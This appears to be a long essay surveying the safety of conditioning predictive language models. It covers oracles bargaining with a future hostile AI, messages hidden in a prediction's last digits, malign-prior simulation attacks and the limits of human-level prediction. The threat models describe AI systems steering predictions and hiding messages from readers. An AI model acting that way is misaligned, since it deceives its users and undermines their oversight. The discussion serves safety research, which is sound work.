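An AI that doesn't exist yet could, in theory, influence a counterfactual oracle. Suppose people ask the oracle on Monday to predict Wednesday's price of wheat, and a hostile AI will take control of the world on Tuesday. If nobody reads the oracle's answer, this AI can reward the oracle by setting Wednesday's price to whatever it predicted. In return, the answer must contain a message that would lead people to build the AI on Monday, which could be hidden in the last digits of the price. The oracle has to give the same answer whether or not anyone will read it, so the answer that earns its reward when nobody reads it also gets the AI built earlier when somebody does.

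If another oracle had made a two-day prediction on Sunday, the AI that now appears on Monday could make the same bargain with it. As long as the oracles' prediction periods keep overlapping, the chain could in theory go back decades.

This route works for the hostile AI only if several conditions hold. The AI has to appear before the prediction's date even if every oracle answers honestly. It has to be willing to reward the oracle for a benefit that arrives only in a different possible world. The oracle also has to choose its answers to earn a reward, which a plain predictor doesn't do.

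The user can also break the chain. Predicting only a few minutes ahead would leave a new AI almost no time to take control and reward the oracle. Leaving one date outside every oracle's prediction period would protect all oracles before that date from any AI that came after it. People could also stop using oracles for ten days whenever a random event hid the answer to a ten-day prediction. These precautions require everyone with an oracle to follow the same rule.

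Two oracles running at the same time could influence each other's predictions even if no hostile AI would otherwise be built. Each could include in its answer the design of an AI that would reward the other. If a random event hid one oracle's answer, but people read the other answer and built the AI it described, that AI would reward the oracle whose answer was hidden. Hiding both answers with the same random event would help, but an oracle might still assign some probability to others existing somewhere.

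Two plain predictors could run into a related problem without bargaining. Suppose one predicts share prices and the other predicts harvests, each ignores its own influence but not the other's, and both publish figures that spell out the code of the same AI. In the world the first predictor models, somebody runs the code found in the harvest figures, and the resulting AI moves share prices until they spell out its code again. The second predictor's figures come true in the same way. Each forecast is correct given the other, even though neither program aims at this outcome. Nothing suggests that real predictors would produce such a strange pair of forecasts, but the example shows why it isn't enough for each program to ignore only its own influence.

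The condition in the running request offers some protection. If no powerful AI exists in the predicted world before 2028, no such AI could take control and make the report come true. The protection fails in histories where powerful AI exists but is hidden, so that the condition only appears to be met.

### A simulation run by an AI

The model may also assign some probability to its data being simulated. Hubinger and colleagues describe a hostile future AI that runs many simulations of the model to influence its predictions. Suppose the model assigns equal probability to being each of 100 copies, one with real data and 99 with simulated data. Its best prediction then depends mostly on what the AI running the simulations will show it next.

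An unlikely condition makes a simulation a more attractive explanation, because convenient coincidences are easy to arrange in one. Even the random number that leads people to discard a report could look suspicious. Moving the prediction into the past doesn't lower the probability the model initially assigns to being in a simulation, since a simulation can be set in any year. Hubinger and colleagues therefore doubt that any condition can solve the problem.

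In 2016, Christiano made a more abstract version of the argument, about an ideal predictor that uses the Solomonoff prior (also called the universal prior). This prior gives each program that could have produced the data a weight proportional to 2⁻ᴸ, where *L* is the program's length in bits, so a program ten bits longer starts out about 1,000 times less probable.

*Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* describes a use for such a predictor that closely resembles the running request. A person will sit in a sealed room and think for a year, and the user wants to read their conclusions in advance.

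Some of the short programs that fit the data could simulate entire universes. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* uses the example of Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a few simple rules. Such rules can produce very complicated patterns, perhaps including beings with goals, who would gradually gain control of their surroundings. The program must also specify where to read its output, such as from one cell at regular intervals. Beings who controlled that cell could choose the program's output.

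If the beings wrote an exact copy of data from Earth, their program would fit everything the predictor had seen. They could then write something else at a moment when people were relying on the prediction. In the sealed-room example, they might write a year's worth of brilliant conclusions, including plans for an AI that serves their interests. They wouldn't need to know much about Earth. In the version that Cohen and Hutter reconstruct, the beings write out data from randomly chosen worlds where a false prediction would be valuable, and occasionally match a real world by luck.

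### Whether the beings' program could be shorter

The argument depends on how many bits each explanation needs. An honest explanation has to describe the laws of physics and then pick out the predictor's data stream from everything happening in the universe. Christiano thought that picking out the data stream would take enough bits that a shorter explanation could exist.

Cohen and Hutter reply that the beings face the same difficulty, because they have to pick out the same stream. They also suggest a simpler explanation, that the data come from a random world where a false prediction would be valuable. This should be shorter because it explains the same data without the beings. If the explanation with the beings were the simplest, people would have to believe it about their own lives too.

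Defenders answer that the beings can choose their targets intelligently. According to a comment on Cohen's 2021 post *Response to "What does the universal prior actually look like?"*, they could sample many civilisations, find the data those civilisations give to such predictors, and concentrate on the data most worth corrupting. A computer program might need more bits to describe "a prediction that matters a great deal to somebody" than to describe a simple universe whose inhabitants work out the idea for themselves. Neither side has counted the bits, and an error of ten bits in either direction would change the odds about a thousandfold.

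The discussion site LessWrong has a page, *Malign Prior Arguments* (last edited in February 2026), that collects later versions and criticisms of the argument. In *Am I confused about the "malign universal prior" argument?*, nostalgebraist objects that no program can compute the universal prior, so if the argument is taken literally, beings inside a program couldn't use the prior or simulate anyone else using it. This is a good objection to the literal version, but real predictors only approximate such a rule, and clever beings might be able to predict an approximation.

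In *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument*, Wyeth says he used to think that a sound rule of reasoning couldn't be fooled in this way. If the rule took the possibility of a simulation seriously, then people should too, so there was no attack. He partly changed his mind after other researchers pointed out that the universal prior doesn't favour explanations in which a predictor is using the data. The beings aim only at data that a predictor will use, so they may gain an advantage that a person reasoning about their own situation wouldn't give them.

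Matolcsi argues in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* that the argument doesn't depend on the universal prior. If he is right, showing that language models don't use that prior isn't enough to dismiss the worry.

### What a trained model might do instead

Jermyn's reply in *Conditioning Generative Models*, that a language model has no obvious reason to favour short programs, also applies here. A model might also never learn to consider simulations, because doing so doesn't improve its predictions in training. Hubinger and colleagues object that a model might learn a very general method of searching for explanations, which would then find simulations as a side effect. This makes the reply more convincing for present models, which learn many specific patterns, than for a predictor capable of writing the report.

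The best protection would be a model with the kind of physical camera described earlier. If it predicts what certain real websites will contain, then the output of a simulated website is irrelevant, however many simulations exist. The model can accept that it might be in a simulation and still answer about the real websites. However, Hubinger and colleagues think users would need to examine the model's internal workings to be confident it has this kind of camera. They also considered a model that refuses to be influenced by simulations, as some people refuse to give in to blackmail. But such a model would be more of an agent than a predictor.

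Cohen and Hutter make a broader argument about any program that learns to imitate people. No human has ever taken control of the whole world, and very few would let humanity die out if they had. A program that did both would be a terrible imitation of a human, and training pushes the program to imitate humans well. They therefore think anyone who predicts a catastrophe should have to justify every step.

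This argument is strong for a program that learns from ordinary human behaviour and has to reproduce it. It applies less well to the running request, because a model trained on the recent web also learns from text by AIs, and the user wants a better report than people normally write. Cohen and Hutter's other replies have a similar limit. For example, they accept that a program able to imitate human planning must have some ability to plan, but point out that producing a plan is different from carrying it out. In this proposal, people read the output and might carry out a harmful plan themselves.

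They are less worried that a model will mistake its task for a story about a superintelligent AI, because it would then predict what a human author would write, and no human author has a working plan for taking over the world.

### What an early cutoff changes

The table compares two requests to a model trained only on text up to the end of 2019. The first is for a report from 2021, which is in the real past, and the second is for a report from 2028. The entries follow from the arguments above and assume that the model can infer it is running after 2021.

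| Source of influence | Report from 2021 | Report from 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Readers of the prediction | Closed, because they can't change 2021 | Open |
| The model's own existence | Open: history may bend towards building it early | Open, and by 2028 the model really does exist |
| Similar predictors | Mostly closed, because those of 2021 were few and weak | Open |
| Messages from a later AI | Closed, because no later AI can change what happened in 2021 | Open if such an AI could appear by 2028 |
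| A simulation | Open | Open |

The assumption about the date may be wrong, because leaving out all text after 2019 also leaves out most of the evidence that 2019 is over. A model that operates as if it were still 2019 might shape its report to influence readers who could act on it before 2021. No one can read the report that early, so the prediction couldn't fulfil itself that way, but a report written to influence people might still influence those who read it in 2026.

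Cohen and Hutter's argument also fits a model with an early cutoff better, because humans wrote nearly everything it learned to imitate.

The case for these dangers is theoretical. Hubinger and colleagues support their account of self-fulfilling predictions with reasoning about training rather than an experiment. Armstrong and O'Rourke tested an oracle in a world that responded to its predictions, but the oracle learned only from answers that nobody read, so the experiment couldn't show whether a predictor would start choosing fixed points by itself.

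Researchers could test this with a similar market. They could give a base model documents explaining how the companies' profits depend on public forecasts, then have it continue two versions of a forecaster's report, one published and one sealed. Predictions near 10.5 in the published version and 6 in the sealed one would show that the model can work out how readers affect the forecast. To test whether it also accounts for its own readers, they would have to compare its forecasts when the surrounding text indicates that people will act on its output and when the text indicates that they won't.

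Influence from a simulation would be much harder to test for. In Christiano's argument, the beings copy the real data perfectly until a prediction is important enough to corrupt, so even a long record of accurate answers to unimportant questions would be no evidence against their influence.

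## How good the answers can be when only humans are predicted

If the model follows every condition in the running request, it predicts a report that people wrote without a powerful AI. However capable the model is, that report can't be better than people could have made it. A user who insists on a better one contradicts the condition that no powerful AI was involved. Suppose the model assigns a one-in-a-million chance to a powerful AI existing in the predicted world, but the user describes a text that no group of people could write. Unless the page is fiction, only the AI could have written it, so the probability that the AI exists rises to near certainty.

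An answer can also be too long for people to have written in the time available. An OpenAI model settled the mathematician Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture with an 18-page proof. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that a later version in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check, had 1.2 million lines. Fifty people writing 100 lines a day each would need 240 working days to write that. A predictor could therefore attribute such a file to people who had a year to write it, but not to people who had only a week.

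### Typical authors, ideal groups and the model's own ability

When the prompt is only a title page, the model produces the work of a typical author, because typical authors write most documents with such titles. The user can raise the standard by naming a better research group or describing a better-funded project. Hubinger and colleagues call the upper limit of this approach the max-human level. It covers any task that some conceivable group of highly capable people could accomplish under perfect conditions in a reasonable time, such as five years.

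The model's own ability also limits how good the answers can be. A weak model that has to predict a prize-winning report will produce a poor imitation. A model more capable than any group of people will write a worse report than it could, because it is predicting what people would write.

The user will usually have to stop well short of the max-human level, because that level includes everything people could conceivably do, while the model predicts what they probably did. Perhaps fifty excellent researchers with five years and unlimited money could find a way to detect every ability that an AI hides. But it is still unsafe to ask for their result if the model gives such a project a one in a million chance of existing and succeeding by 2028.

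### Asking for a little more each time

Hubinger and colleagues suggest a way to avoid asking a model for more than it can deliver. The user lists conditions from most to least likely, measures the quality of the output for each in turn, and stops when it no longer improves. Asking for more than the model can deliver will often still get its best work, but it adds risk without improving quality. They therefore advise against asking a model for a full solution to alignment until it can produce one.

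The table applies this to a report, dated March 2028 and set during a chip shortage, on how to test whether a model is hiding its abilities. All the figures are invented. Reviewers mark the reports out of 100, and the last column uses the earlier formula, assuming a baseline of 0.01 per cent and a hidden AI that can meet any condition.

| What the user asks for | Chance of this without a hidden AI | Average mark | Chance of a hidden AI |
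|---|---|---|---|
| A report by safety researchers | 20% | 52 | 0.05% |
| A report by a leading group | 5% | 64 | 0.2% |
| A report that won a major prize | 1% | 71 | 1.0% |
| The best report of the decade | 0.2% | 72 | 4.8% |
| A complete solution | 0.01% | 71 | 50% |

Asking for the prize-winning report is better than asking for the best report of the decade. The second request adds one mark, which may be due to chance, and makes a hidden AI almost five times as likely.

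The user can find this out only by sampling reports from the riskier condition, and one report isn't enough. If the marks for single reports have a standard deviation of 15, then even with 20 reports per condition, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of nearly 5 marks. If each report has a 4.8 per cent risk of coming from a hidden AI and the risks are independent, there is a 62 per cent chance that at least one of the 20 does, so the test would be far more dangerous than the single report it was meant to make safer.

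The user could avoid this by testing the same author descriptions on tasks that a program can mark, such as mathematics problems with known answers, so that nobody has to read the output. The user would then have to assume that reports stop improving at the same point as the mathematics answers do.

The procedure also works only if the model's reports stop improving while the conditions are still safe. Suppose a stronger model gets marks of 52, 66, 78, 87 and 96 for the same five requests. Its reports keep improving, so the user would continue to the last request, where half the reports come from a hidden AI. The hidden AI might even be the reason for the improvement. The user therefore also needs a fixed limit on risk.

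Hubinger and colleagues expect that no request will be dangerous at first, because early models will have no dangerous abilities. As models improve, carefully chosen conditions may bring out everything they can do. Hubinger and colleagues know of no safe way to bring out abilities beyond the max-human level.

### Chess models that beat their teachers

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, used chess to test whether a model trained to predict people can outperform the best of them. They trained models with 50 million parameters on games from the website Lichess, excluding players whose skill rating was above a set limit. The models learned from written lists of moves, without seeing the board or the players' ratings. Each then played 300 games against the chess program Stockfish.

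The models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500, but only at a temperature close to zero. At a temperature of 1, a model's moves are a mixture of what the players would do. Zhang and colleagues proved that such a mixture can't do better on average than the best player, if all the players contribute equally in every position.

A low temperature turns the mixture into a majority vote. Suppose 40 per cent of players find the best move in some position, and the rest are split evenly among six different mistakes. A model at a temperature of 1 plays the best move 40 per cent of the time. At a temperature close to zero, it plays the best move every time, because each mistake has only 10 per cent of the votes. In the experiment, the model trained on the weakest players chose the best move 22.6 per cent of the time, and lowering the temperature raised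 this to 29.6 per cent. Its chance of winning improved only slightly on average, but much more in a few positions.

A vote helps only when people make different mistakes. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did no better than those players, whose moves also varied less. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a 1000-rated player is like a 1500-rated player who makes random errors, but that a 1500-rated player isn't like a 2000-rated player who does.

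Removing errors in this way is very different from superhuman insight. The model will fall into a trap every time if 60 per cent of players would, and no vote can find a winning move that nobody would think of. Zhang and colleagues say that their results are not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond a human expert.

The method is also less useful for research than for chess. A chess move is a complete decision, but a language model picks one token at a time, and picking the most common token at each step doesn't produce the best idea. Original ideas are rare by definition, so a low temperature tends to exclude them.

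### Combining what different people know

In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied other ways for a model to surpass the people it learns from. They invented a world of fictional people and places, simulated experts who each knew part of it, and trained language models on what the experts wrote.

A model trained on 100 experts answered more than 80 per cent of questions correctly when each expert was right about only 20 per cent of the facts but made independent errors. Real experts often share misconceptions, so another experiment used experts who wrote mostly about their own subjects. With enough of these experts, the model was almost always right, even though no expert knew more than a tenth of the facts.

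Combining facts was harder. Some questions required a fact from each of two experts, so no single expert could answer them. The model got 34 per cent of these right, compared with 20 per cent for simple shortcuts, and more than 60 per cent when it wrote out the intermediate step.

These models surpassed every individual expert, but a group of experts could have done the same by talking to each other. A report that combines a cryptographer's knowledge with a lawyer's is therefore still within the max-human level. To go further, a model would have to discover something the experts couldn't work out together. Abreu and colleagues note that their framework doesn't cover discovering new skills.

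### When the model knows better than the author

Some AI safety writers argue that each person a model simulates is at most about as intelligent as the smartest human in its training data. Even if the model contained a better theory of physics than any physicist has, it would never output that theory, because no physicist would have written it.

Predicting what people write can take more ability than the writers have. An author can multiply two large primes and print the product followed by the primes, but a model has to factor the product to predict the primes. A scientist can run an experiment and record the result, but the model has to predict the result from the description of the experiment. Training can therefore keep improving a model beyond the ability of any author in its data.

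Both arguments can be right, because one concerns the simulated author and the other concerns the model. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) showed this difference in Maia-2, which predicts the move a chess player with a given rating would make. They used positions where Maia-2 blundered when predicting weak players but found the best move when predicting strong ones. Probes on its internal activity detected 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a piece, with about 96 per cent accuracy, and the rating made almost no difference. Maia-2 still represented the threat when it predicted a player who would overlook it.

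The researchers then retrained only the last layer of the network, which converts this internal activity into a move. For the weakest players, the share of best moves rose from 14.4 to 82.8 per cent. The result shows that a predicted author's mistakes can be a poor guide to what the model can do. It doesn't measure how much ability a weak performance usually hides, because the researchers had selected positions that Maia-2 could already solve at a higher rating.

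A capable predictor might likewise represent a flaw in a safety argument internally and still write the argument, because the researchers it is predicting would have missed the flaw. Further training might get the model to give the better answer, as it did for Maia-2, but the model would then no longer be predicting those researchers.

*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) used the same network design both to predict people's moves and to play as well as possible. Maia-3, which learned from human games, predicted the player's actual move 57.1 per cent of the time, a record. A network of the same design, trained on games that a chess program had played against itself, added more than 100 rating points to the program Leela Chess Zero, which went on to beat Stockfish in major tournaments. The human limit therefore comes from what the network learns to predict rather than from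 its design.

Maia-3 also illustrates when a user should stop asking for a stronger player. The strongest people have ratings of around 3000, but *Matilda* (2026) puts the model's effective ceiling at 2600. Asking it to predict a 3000-rated player would make the condition less likely and probably wouldn't improve the predicted moves.

### What current systems can do without the limit

Companies train their leading systems to succeed at tasks, whether or not a person could have done the same. Mathematics is one way to compare these systems with the limit of human ability. For a test published in September 2026, Thomas Bloom, who maintains a catalogue of Erdős's problems, chose 68 that nobody had solved. A human solution to any of them would merit a paper in a high-level journal.

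Epoch AI gave five systems one attempt at each problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra solved two and the other four solved none. In further attempts, mostly with larger budgets, Astra solved three more, which brought the total cost to over $220,000. Each solution had to be in Lean, so a system could have found a proof and still failed because it couldn't translate it in time.

Progress since then has been fast. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists 17 of the 68 as solved by 29 October, many of them in OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs that month.

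None of this clearly exceeds the max-human level. A large group of excellent mathematicians with five undisturbed years might have solved many of these problems. But solving so many within a few months would have been very unlikely without AI. If a user now asks a predictor for a sudden batch of such proofs by people, the more natural explanation for the proofs is that an AI wrote them.

The human limit would also do less harm in safety research than in mathematics. A computer can check a Lean proof, so its author doesn't have to be trustworthy. A report on how to make AI systems safe can't be checked that way, so an honest report by able people could be more useful than a cleverer one whose author might want to mislead readers.

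### The cost of working like a person

Astra spent about 15 hours on each of the two problems it solved in the main test. It could run programs, keep notes and hand parts of the work to other AI agents. A predictor can also write out its reasoning before it answers, but under this proposal that reasoning has to be what a person would have written.

Hubinger and colleagues consider this a serious disadvantage, because a way of dividing up a problem that suits a person may not suit the model. The user could ask for people whose strengths and weaknesses resemble the model's, but this makes it more likely that the author is an AI. The predicted people could instead be ones who divide up problems for an AI, but then their world must contain one.

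An agent might also be better than a predictor at deciding how to use its computing power. Hubinger and colleagues reply that any good predictor must also do this, since it can't represent the whole world in equal detail. They are also not very worried that a predictor will waste capacity on details such as whether an author would write "big" or "large". A prompt that makes the style and format obvious would leave more of the model's capacity for the research.

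A further difficulty for a commercial product is that if a user asks a predicted human assistant whether it is human, the accurate prediction is "yes". Hubinger and colleagues suggest having a second model rewrite the answers as if they came from an AI, but admit that such fixes could make the condition stranger and make an AI author more likely.

### Whether anybody would accept the limit

Hubinger and colleagues hope that the first models capable of transforming the world will be below the max-human level. Careful conditions could then elicit nearly everything these models can do, and people could use the resulting research to prepare for stronger models. The method would only have to work until researchers had something better.

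Users can also make useful requests that are much less ambitious than asking for a solution to alignment. Hubinger and colleagues suggest asking the predicted researchers how to condition a predictor safely. Humans are more likely to make progress on that question, so progress on it is less reason to suspect that an AI was involved. The researchers might conclude that there is no safe way, and a careful developer could then have wasted its lead on building the predictor. A user could also predict one able researcher on an unusually good day. If one day in ten is that good, conditioning on a single such day is safe enough when the baseline is low. Twenty such days in a row have a probability of one in 10²⁰ if they are independent, so the user would have to request them in separate runs.

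The argument that developers would lose little by keeping models as predictors was stronger in 2023 than it is now. Hubinger and colleagues argued that year that pretraining used the vast majority of the computing power, and that later training mostly brought out abilities a model already had. They accepted that if later training produced something other than a predictor, developers would have to stop or substantially change that training. Astra's proofs came from long stretches of independent work with tools, and a company would be reluctant to give up the training that makes such work possible.

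Competition makes this harder still. A company that accepts the human limit gives up any superhuman abilities its models have, while its rivals can sell theirs. Even if every company built predictors, a careless prompt is easy to type, so one group's caution wouldn't stop another from asking for superhuman work.

This is a strong argument against expecting the whole industry to accept the limit. It is much weaker against a safety team that uses a predictor only for reports it cannot check, and uses other systems for work that a computer can verify. Rivals' progress would still determine how long such a team has to read, test and apply the predicted research before systems beyond the max-human level arrive.
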